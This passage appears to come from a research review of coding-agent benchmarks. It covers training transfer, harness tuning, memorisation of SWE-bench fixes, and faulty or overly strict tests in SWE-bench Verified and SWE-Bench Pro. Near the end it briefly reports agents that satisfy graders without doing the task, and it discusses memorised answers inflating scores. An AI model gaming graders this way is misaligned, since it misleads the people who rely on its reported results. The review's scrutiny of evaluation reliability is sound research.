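The same group also improved a model's software engineering score with training that included no software engineering. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and files. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then practised the same tasks with RL. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

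That is a net gain of about 42 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, those 112 tasks should have split roughly evenly, and a split of 77 to 35 is very unlikely to be chance.

The trained model also worked differently. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Ritchie and colleagues found similar changes in office and coding tasks. In a library task, the original model copied 44 books from a catalogue without checking that the list was complete, while the trained model compared two views of the catalogue first. In a software task, the original model moved some functions but missed other code that still called them from the old location. The trained model searched for that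 code and updated it.

This result may have less interesting explanations, though. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same training in more detail and reports that the office tasks included some command-line work. The training also rewarded effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making at least six tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. If the model used to give up early, learning to keep going could improve its results on almost any task. On Terminal-Bench 2, where command-line skill should help most, the gain was only 2.8 points, which is some evidence that the model had not mainly learned to use a terminal.

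The imitation stage is another possible source. Kimi K2.6's attempts may have passed on general working habits that the RL stage did little to change. Mehta and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the two stages. They also didn't train a second copy on the same amount of software work, so it's unknown whether office tasks are a good substitute for coding practice or only better than no practice.

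### Tuning the harness instead of the model

Developers can also fit a harness to a benchmark. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and tuned the harness of Monet, a Salesforce agent. Their system proposes a small edit to the prompts, tools or control loop, runs the edited agent on a set of tasks, and keeps the edit if the agent solves more tasks without failing too many that it solved before. It also combines successful edits from different versions.

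On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the tuned harness raised the score from 75.5% to 83.2%, but Zhang and colleagues tuned and scored it on the same 89 tasks. Their TerminalWorld experiment is more informative because they tuned the harness on 94 tasks and held back another 41 for the final test. The score rose from 50.5% to 100% on the tuning tasks, but only from 61.0% to 68.3% on the unseen ones, or from 25 tasks to 28. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the system used a changing selection of the tuning tasks, but most of the apparent improvement clearly didn't carry over to new tasks of the same kind. This round of tuning may not explain the three extra tasks either, since an earlier harness with a different set of added skills, not tuned on TerminalWorld, also solved 28 of the 41.

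Zhang and colleagues then took the harness they had tuned on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, it solved 84.2% of the tasks, while a different harness designed for fixing bugs solved 80.8%. The tuning therefore hadn't made the harness useless elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues give no score for the untuned Monet harness on SWE-bench Verified, so the tuning may have raised the score, left it unchanged or lowered it by a few points. They didn't test the reverse, tuning a harness on SWE-bench Verified and running it on command-line tasks, because they lacked a sound score to tune it with.

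The tuned harness does resemble Surge's trained models in its focus on checking work against what the task asked for. All seven new sets of instructions it gained for the agent concern this kind of checking. The habit should be useful in most engineering, so some transfer is plausible, though the experiment doesn't measure it.

### Does contest practice help with repository work?

Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of contest practice raises a more specific question, which is how much contest training helps a model repair real projects. Nvidia, the chipmaker, published figures that come close to an answer. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained small models in a series of RL stages, one kind of task at a time, and tested them after each stage. In the contest stage, the models practised on 9,800 programming problems and earned a reward only when their code passed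 every test. The changes for two of the models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, were:

| RL stage, in order | 8B, LiveCodeBench | 8B, SWE-bench Verified | 14B, LiveCodeBench | 14B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | +10.5 | +2.1 | +9.2 | +4.3 |
| Following instructions | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +2.3 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Contest problems | +4.1 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.1 |
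| Repository repair | −0.4 | +5.6 | −0.2 | +3.5 |

Training on contest problems improved contest scores but did little or nothing for repository repair. A third model, also with 8 billion parameters, gained 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Verified after the same contest training. Training on repository repair didn't improve contest scores either. Wang and colleagues attribute the small changes outside contests to normal variation between tests.

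The human-preference stage helped most overall, although it contained no maths or coding prompts. In this stage, a separate model that had learned which answers people prefer scored the responses. Wang and colleagues found that this made the models less wordy and repetitive, and they credit it with improving the models' reasoning. Transfer between subjects therefore happens in small models, but in this case it may have come from fixing a general fault that was lowering every score.

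The figures don't isolate the effect of contest training. Before any RL, the models had already been trained to imitate worked examples of both contest problems and repository repairs, so they may already have had any skill that contest training could add. Each stage also built on the one before, and there was no control model trained on something else with the same amount of compute. On SWE-bench Verified, the models followed a fixed sequence of steps (find the file, write a repair, check it) instead of working freely as agents, so the scores would show little of any improvement in planning.

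The finished 14-billion-parameter model still shows how far apart the two skills can be. On the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school pupils, it performed at silver-medal level, which few engineers could match. It solved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified, although most of those tasks are short jobs for an engineer. That was a good result for a general model of its size in 2025.

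### Why do the results disagree?

Much of the disagreement between JetBrains and Surge may come from how they tested the models. In most of JetBrains' Django tests, a model wrote a single answer and couldn't run anything. In Surge's tests, the model worked in a harness, often for around a hundred steps, and could test its code and fix the problems it found. A habit of checking every requirement before finishing is far more useful in a harness. JetBrains' own harness experiment supports this explanation. On the same task, SWE-agent-LM-32B beat its base model by 2.5 points without a harness and by 31 points with one.

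The training method probably matters as well. Shibaev and colleagues' own fine-tuning used imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, whereas Surge's coding study used only RL. *SWE-RL* (February 2025) compares the two methods more directly. It trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix reported bugs, one by RL and another by imitation. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, the original model scored 76.2%, the RL version 79.9% and the imitation version 73.2%. Each version differs from the original by only five or six problems, but across five kinds of task outside bug fixing, *SWE-RL* reports improvements with RL and declines with imitation. This pattern is plausible because imitation pushes a model towards someone else's way of answering, while RL strengthens whichever of the model's own attempts work.

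DeepSWE-Preview fits the same pattern. Mehta and colleagues note that its makers trained it by RL alone, and it was the only one of the seven models in the JetBrains study with more gains than losses. It was also the only one built on Qwen3-32B, so its better results could be due to a better starting point. The office-work model had an imitation stage and still improved at software, so imitation doesn't always prevent transfer.

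Size clearly affects how well a model retains its earlier behavior. In one SWE-agent family, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on method generation fell from 52.9% to 5.9%, mostly because of formatting, while the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose slightly. On program repair, though, all four of the 32-billion-parameter models built on Qwen2.5-Coder got worse, so greater size within this range didn't make the training transfer to that task. Kimi K2.7 Code is about 30 times larger than those models, but it was also trained and tested differently. None of these studies shows how training on Surge's tasks would have affected a 32-billion-parameter model.

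Variety in the training tasks should help too. Ritchie and colleagues argue that a shortcut for one spreadsheet program is useful in only a few of their office tasks, while better checking is useful in nearly all of them, so training on the whole set favours checking. Shibaev and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned on only one kind of task from one codebase. The argument is sensible, but none of the studies varied the mix of tasks while keeping everything else the same.

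Mehta and colleagues also give some credit to their graders, because a model that can't see the tests has to work out for itself what to check. However, hidden tests are common in coding RL, so they can't by themselves explain why Surge's tasks worked well. The more unusual features were the itemised requirements and the rule that any broken feature cancels the reward. The team didn't test whether those mattered, which would have required training another copy of the model on the same tasks with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

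## How much of a high score is memory?

Surge AI could rule out copied tasks as the source of its gains because some of its benchmarks were newer than its training data. The same argument doesn't work for SWE-bench Verified, because most of its fixes date from before 2023 and the training data of nearly all leading models extends to 2024 or later.

### How answers get into training data

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) describes the main way benchmark answers get into training data. Companies that train models on code usually collect each project's files as they stood shortly before the training cutoff, so that the model learns current versions of the software. A bug fixed in 2021 normally stays fixed, so the files from 2024 contain the correction. In one SWE-bench Verified task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the whole fix replaces "1" with "right" on a single line. A model trained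 on a later copy of that file has seen the corrected line, although nothing marks it as the answer to a bug report.

The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, includes code up to September 2023. It contains all 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of the reference patches. Companies rarely publish their training data, but Wu and colleagues found signs of the benchmark's projects in every closed model they analysed.

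Ordinary text can also reveal a fix. Bug reports and their discussion threads are public, and release notes list what changed in each version. SWE-bench is also public, and it pairs each task with its reference patch.

### OpenAI's probe

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. An engineer who didn't already know the name would have had to guess it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a reference to an edit_only parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are Django versions. The model had evidently learned about it from the release notes.

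OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's number, description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details of the task. It could change its approach after each reply or write the first words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

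All three models could recall something, but the published examples aren't equally strong. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the fix to Django's username rule, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given a task number and part of a sentence, and it produced the exact condition that another Django fix had added. OpenAI counts this as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the new lines too early in the function, where they would lock out users of sites that log people in by, say, email address.

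Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of Astropy word for word, including a comment. The fix deleted those lines, so an agent working on the task could read them in the unfixed code anyway. The quotation proves that Opus 4.5 had memorised part of Astropy, but it's weaker evidence that the model had memorised the fix.

OpenAI did not say how many tasks each model could recall. When it ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch word for word.

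### From recall to a higher score

Recall raises a score only on tasks the model would otherwise have failed. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on OpenAI's three examples and six other tasks, five separate times each. On each of the two Django examples, the model wrote the same patch all five times, without reasoning first or seeing the project's code, and the patch passed the tests. On the Astropy example, it reasoned about the problem and wrote different patches.

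So memory alone can be enough to pass. But both Django fixes are tiny, and a current agent that could read the code would probably have found them anyway. The edit_only task is better evidence of an inflated score, because the model needed information that the task didn't supply.

A simple formula separates the two questions. Let *a* be the model's ability, meaning its success rate without memorised answers. Let *c* be the share of tasks it has memorised and *b* its success rate on those. The score is then

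$$S = (1-c)\,a + c\,b$$

If ability is 60%, the memorised share is 20% and the model always succeeds on that share, the score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%. Memory has added 8 points. In general it adds *c*(*b* − *a*), so a model can recall a great many answers and gain little if it could have solved those tasks anyway. With an ability of 90%, the same memorised fifth would add only 2 points. (The formula assumes that the memorised tasks are as hard as the others.)

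The formula also limits how much of a high score memory can explain. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody has published its memorised share, but even if it had memorised 20% of the tasks perfectly, it must have solved about 94% of the rest. At 65%, it must still have solved about 86% of the rest. Its success rate on the other tasks could be low only if it had memorised nearly the whole benchmark. For GPT-5.2, the 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so recall on those tasks can have added at most 6.2 points to its score, though it may have helped on other tasks too.

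Wu and colleagues tried to estimate ability directly by removing every task whose fix was probably in a model's training data. The first two columns below come from their results. The remaining tasks were harder than the full set: about 14% were rated at one to four hours of work, compared with 8% in the full set. The last column corrects for this by weighting each difficulty level by its share of the full set.

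| Model and release date | All 500 tasks | After removal | After removal, original difficulty mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Before the correction, GPT-4's score fell by 42.5% of its original value and Doubao-Seed's by 5.2%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. The formula predicts the same trend, since a stronger model has less to gain from memory. After the correction, the two newer models lose about 1 and 4 points. With only 149 to 174 tasks left, differences that small could be due to chance. The method also detects fixes that the model could have memorised, whether or not it did.

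### Disguising the projects

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks and disguised the projects. If a model solves a Django bug partly because it has seen Django's code so often, it should do worse when the same code looks unfamiliar. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four changes that keep the bug and the program's behaviour the same:

| Change | Fall in SWE-bench Verified score |
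|---|---|
| Reword the bug report | 0 to 2.0 points |
| Rename the project's files, functions and variables | 6.0 to 7.4 points |
| Reorder the functions within a file | 0.8 to 3.4 points |
| Rewrite the code around the bug so that it behaves the same | 1.2 to 2.8 points |
| All four together | 6.0 to 14.4 points |

Renaming is the most thorough change. Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite, with "Query" becoming "Ledger" in other names too. The agent sees only the invented names, and software translates those in its commands back into the real ones. The team made the last two changes, reordering and rewriting, only in the code that the reference patch touches. They kept a changed version only if its pass-to-pass tests still passed and its fail-to-pass tests still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 samples of each kind of change.

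With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. The team found these signs by giving each model a bug report piece by piece and checking its replies for details not yet provided. Every model recalled some details on more than 65% of tasks, and parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

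The agents also took 62% to 116% more actions on the disguised projects. The two models that the team analysed in detail used over 80% of their extra actions to find the relevant code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

These falls might have nothing to do with memory, because renaming could make the task harder for anyone. A programmer can guess roughly what the code does from the name "QuerySet", but "LedgerSuite" is misleading. As a control, the team gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, so it could not have memorised the answers. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both before and after the four changes. If the changes made every task harder, the score should have fallen here too.

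The control is too small to be conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. A similar loss in the control would be four or five of 19 tasks, which chance variation could easily hide. The team ran the control on only one model, so nobody knows whether the other three models' results would have stayed about the same.

Even a much larger control of this kind couldn't separate memorised answers from familiarity with a project. A developer who has used Django for years finds things faster than a newcomer, and we would call that expertise. Models have a similar advantage, which is useful to anyone who works on Django but not to a company with private code. The disguise removes this advantage along with any help from memorised fixes. GPT-5.4-mini's score also fell, from 70.4 to 65.7, when it answered questions about three disguised projects, a task with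 no bug to fix. A better test would disguise Django and use bugs reported after the model's training, so that the project would be familiar to the model but the fixes would not.

An older experiment has the same ambiguity. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang and colleagues tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing without seeing the project's structure. According to Song, the models were right up to 76% of the time on the benchmark's projects and up to 53% on others. Models can thus get as far as 53% using the wording of a bug report and common naming habits. The difference suggests that the models had seen the benchmark's projects before, but they could have learned where Django keeps its code without learning any of the fixes.

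### Copied code in finished work

Researchers can also look for memorised code in what agents write during an ordinary test, with no one prompting them to recall anything. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, asked 13 models to build 186 complete programs from written specifications. Each task was based on a public project, but the agent started with an empty folder and had no internet access. The team, at Meta, then split both the agent's code and the original into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, which are the names, numbers and symbols that make up code. With *G*₁₂ as the runs in the agent's code and *R*₁₂ as those in the original, they calculated

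$$\text{containment} = \frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

A value of 50% means that half of the runs in the agent's code also appear in the original. Eight of the 13 models never exceeded 50% on any task. Three Claude models did so often:

| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Pass rate on tasks above 50%, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
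| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |

At 98%, the agent had almost certainly reproduced the original from memory. But copying was not reliably associated with higher grades. Opus 5's advantage of 9.6 points equals two or three tasks out of 25, so it could be chance. If heavily copied tasks are counted as the memorised share, the mixture formula applied to these figures implies that memory would have changed the three models' overall scores by between −0.1 and 1.3 points. That estimate would be too low if the models tended to copy on the hardest tasks.

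Copying may help so little because a program passes only if it satisfies every hidden test. An agent that remembers most of a project still has to write the missing parts and make everything work together.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign of copying in refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The tasks come from changes that public projects had already accepted. Experts at Scale AI, a data company, wrote new instructions, but the original solutions remained public. The team compared the lines added by each passing solution with those in the reference patch, using Jaccard similarity (the number of lines in both divided by the number in either). The average was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. When agents wrote tests instead, it was only 0.08 to 0.11.

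Raghavendra and colleagues understate the overlap in the refactoring patches when they read the figures as a third to a half of the added lines being shared. If two patches add the same number of lines, a Jaccard similarity of 0.51 means that they share about two-thirds of them. Some overlap is natural, because refactoring largely moves existing code. But an average could hide a few exact copies among many original solutions, and this screen would miss a model that remembered the design of a solution but wrote its own lines.

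### Newer projects can contain old code

Material newer than a model's training cutoff can still contain code the model has memorised. Wu and colleagues tested three older models, including GPT-4o, on 580 projects created in the last three months of 2023, after the models' reported cutoffs. They picked snippets that recur within a project and end in a word that is rare elsewhere. They gave a model the start of each snippet and counted how often it produced the rare word. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, for example, guessing would produce six or more hits in 20 attempts only about 1% of the time.

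By this test, 68, 78 and 82 of the 580 projects (12% to 14%) showed strong signs of memorisation. Some of these are probably false alarms, since a 5% significance threshold could flag up to 29 projects by chance. Others did contain old material. One is a collection of teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content has been public since 2018.

This finding is about new projects, whereas the SchrodingerRepo control used new tasks. A fix first written after the cutoff can't have been in the training data, even if the surrounding code was. New tasks therefore still protect well against memorization, and private ones can protect better.

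### How developers screen for memorised tasks

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has kept reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and it checks whether its conclusions still hold without the tasks that models may have memorised. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any model's patch for a task looked memorised, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score.

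Anthropic then varied how suspicious a patch had to be for the filter to remove its task. If Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models had come from memory, it should have shrunk as the filter became stricter. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the analysis, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every setting on all three versions of SWE-bench that Anthropic used. At one reference setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks and narrowed the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic left out the image-based benchmark MMMU-Pro because many of its images were in the training data and equivalent new questions were hard to make.

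Anthropic gave less detail when it released Claude Opus 4.7 the same month. It said in a footnote that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench tasks, and that with those tasks excluded, "Opus 4.7's margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds". *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, objects that Anthropic still advertised the unfiltered 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, and disclosed neither the flagged tasks nor the filtered score. Readers therefore couldn't fairly compare that figure with the 58.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. A stable margin between two Claude models is evidence of real improvement, but both scores could still be too high by a similar amount. These screens also depend on visible copying, so they could miss a model that remembered only the name edit_only and wrote the rest of the patch itself.

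## Do the automatic tests grade the work correctly?

The Django task that requires edit_only is a bad test even for a model that has memorised nothing, because a good engineer working only from the description would probably fail it. Other tests accept wrong or unfinished work.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less widely used programming languages, includes examples of tests rejecting correct work and accepting incomplete work. In one task, the agent had to make an Erlang project accept text written in the style of Elixir, a related language, as well as in the older Erlang style. Claude Opus 5.5 produced a correct patch in each of three attempts, but the original tests rejected all three at a check on the older style. The same patches passed after the benchmark's makers repaired the tests. In another task, the original tests covered only five of the error types the code had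 to handle, and they accepted an incomplete patch.

A false fail lowers a score and a false pass raises it. Let *a* be the share of tasks that a model truly solves, *f* the share of right solutions that the tests reject, and *p* the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The score is then

$$S = a(1-f) + (1-a)\,p$$

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro. It picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times each, and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. For DeepSWE the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. Putting those rates into the formula gives:

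| Tasks truly solved | Score on SWE-Bench Pro | Score on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 42.3% | 49.6% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| 100% | 76.0% | 98.9% |

At these rates, SWE-Bench Pro scores weak models slightly too high and strong ones much too low. It also shrinks the gaps between models, so a true lead of 30 points shows up as about 20. But Datacurve is judging a rival's benchmark, and 30 tasks is a small sample. The rates also can't hold for every model, because the best score on SWE-Bench Pro is now 80.3%, higher than the table gives for a perfect model.

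### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

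The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them (35.5%), the tests were too strict and passed only solutions written in one particular way. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had assorted problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first kind of flaw. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a project's code, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to specify what kind of value a variable holds. The contributor who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, which the hidden tests load by name but the bug report doesn't mention. An agent could make the diagrams correct and still fail, because without that function the test file crashes before checking any diagrams.

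The other kind appears in a SymPy task about nthroot_mod, a function that finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder after division. A user reported that it sometimes missed zero as an answer. The original contributor fixed that bug and two others in one pull request, and the benchmark includes all of the tests but only one of the three bug reports. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the bug described in the task and then failed the tests for the other two.

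The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Some of the other 362 may be flawed too, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting most good solutions. Those tests could easily be accepting bad solutions, though, since a task whose test passes almost anything would have given o3 no trouble and wouldn't have been in the sample.

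On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of the faulty tests and the memorised answers. It advised other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Scores have kept rising anyway. A model that solved every task except the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible would score 83.6%, so at least 11 points of Claude Fable 5's 95.0% must come from those 82. Some of them were evidently easier than the reviewers thought. But a lead gained above 84% is still poor evidence of better engineering, because it depends on tasks that good engineering alone isn't enough to solve.

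### Patches that shouldn't have passed

*SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for wrong patches among those that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Its system identifies which parts of the program a correct fix affects and writes tests for any that the original tests never run. It then writes patches that look right but aren't, keeps those that pass the existing tests, and adds new tests to catch them. For the invented calendar library, it might add a test for 2028 to catch the patch that handles only 2024.

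The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. The patches came from the benchmark's top 30 submissions, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all 30 changed rank. With 500 tasks per submission, the rejections would lower the average score from about 74% to 59%.

Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because stronger tests can also reject patches that work. When the SWE-ABS team inspected its new tests, it found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference patch, and it revised or removed them before counting. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of grading methods, points out that the final count still depends on the behaviour the revised tests accept as correct.

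For the average submission in that group, false passes may have added about 15 points to the score, and false fails on the 82 flawed tasks could have taken away up to 16. False fails can lower the scores of the best current models by much less. Fable 5 fails only 5% of SWE-bench Verified, so they can lower its score by at most 5 points. False passes could be raising its score by more than that, unless it writes far fewer faulty patches than the models that SWE-ABS tested.

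### SWE-Bench Pro has similar faults

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and more realistic than SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro's reference patches change an average of 107 lines across four files, and at launch the best models solved about 23% of the 731 public tasks. Scale AI also tried to prevent unfair failures. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, experts rewrote each bug report or request as a problem statement and a list of requirements. Where needed, they added an interface, which can specify what names to use. People also checked that the tests were relevant and gave the same result each time.

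The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, a blog post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Its author, who used Claude for the analysis, found that many tests barely checked the requested change. In one task, people should be able to register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another task, the tests require a wrong answer. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has an "is not one of" rule that should be true when a value isn't on a list. Its developers first wrote the rule backwards and corrected it later. The benchmark uses the tests from before the correction, so an agent that follows the requirements fails.

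OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, sometime after mid-June 2026. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before reading the agents' analysis.

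The agent review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises this as about 30%. The engineers tended to find more than one fault in a task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher. Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

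OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It blames the way the tasks were made. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and don't try to allow for every other good solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual also come from real projects and their tests were rated much better. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests, and 278 of SWE-bench Multilingual's 300 tasks (93%) met its standard, compared with 461 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 (63%). DeepSWE had the highest share, with 110 of 113 (97%).

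Estimates of how many tasks are faulty vary because auditors count different things. A commenter on the blog post, who had audited the whole benchmark, considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an October revision, removed 89 tasks and repaired 391 others, together 66% of the original. But its auditors also looked for instructions that gave away too much of the solution, which makes a task easier.

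It's unclear whether Scale AI has responded to OpenAI's audit. A February note in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* code repository announced the removal of some outdated tests, including some that worked only in 2025. The commenter reported the unsolvable tasks there and got no reply.

### What a score of 80.3% implies

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most about 70%. By OpenAI's figures, then, the top model passed at least about a third of the broken tasks, though OpenAI doesn't say exactly how many.

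A model that scores 80.3% fails 19.7% of the tasks. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, the assumption most favorable to the benchmark, the model must also have passed some broken tasks. These make up 7.7% of the benchmark by the agent review's count (27.4% − 19.7%) and 14.4% by the engineers' count.

Weak tests are the obvious explanation, since they let incomplete work through. They don't cover all of it:

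| Share of all 731 tasks | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Broken but passed, at least | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Labelled as having weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Broken, passed and not labelled weak, at least | 3.6% | 5.0% |

So the model passed at least 26 tasks, or 36 by the engineers' count, whose main fault should have made them harder. The true numbers are probably larger, because even a very good model fails some sound tasks. If it failed one sound task in ten, the broken tasks it passed made up about 15% of the benchmark, or 21% by the engineers' count.

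Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a broken task can still be solvable. For example, a model can sometimes guess an unstated name from the way the rest of the project is written. Some tasks labelled as too strict may also have weak tests, since the engineers often found several faults in the same task. Other passes may come from memory of the original fix. Agents also sometimes satisfy a grader without doing the task. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found this in machine-learning work, and The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June for this reason.

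The same arithmetic limits how misleading the score can be. Even if the best model passed every broken task, it must also have passed 73% of the sound ones by the agent review's count of broken tasks, or 70% by the engineers' count. It could also have passed every sound task. The faults therefore leave its success rate on sound tasks very uncertain, but they can't explain most of the rise from 23.3%.

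### Why strict tests reward memory

Strict tests usually lower models' scores, but not equally, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the names and choices that the tests require. Memorization adds little on a fair task that the model would probably solve anyway. But if a test requires a function name that the model would otherwise guess 5% of the time, memorization can raise its chance of passing to nearly 100%.

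Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 15 of them, each from a different project, require unguessable names. Two equally good models each solve 80 of the other 85. The first model's training data included none of the 15 names, and it scores 80%. The second was trained on release notes that gave ten of the names, and it scores 90%. The ten-point gap would look like a difference in engineering ability, but it comes entirely from the training data.

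GPT-5.2 had this kind of advantage on the edit_only task. The commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* complained that some SWE-Bench Pro tasks measure a model's ability "to read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

Writing the missing details into the instructions removes that advantage, because the agent no longer has to guess names, but it can also leave the agent little to design. According to the same blog post, SWE-Bench Pro's requirement lists often go well beyond what the tests need and describe how the original developer built the solution. The auditors for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* treated very long requirement sections as a warning sign because such sections often transcribed the reference patch.

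### When the grader is a stopwatch

Some benchmarks ask agents to make working code faster, so the grader has to measure time as well as correctness. Running times vary with the machine and what else it is running. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (July 2026) checked three of these benchmarks by testing their reference patches. They ran all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine and applied each benchmark's original rule for what counts as an improvement. GSO, for example, requires the code to run at least 1.2 times as fast, with a slightly lower threshold for some tests.

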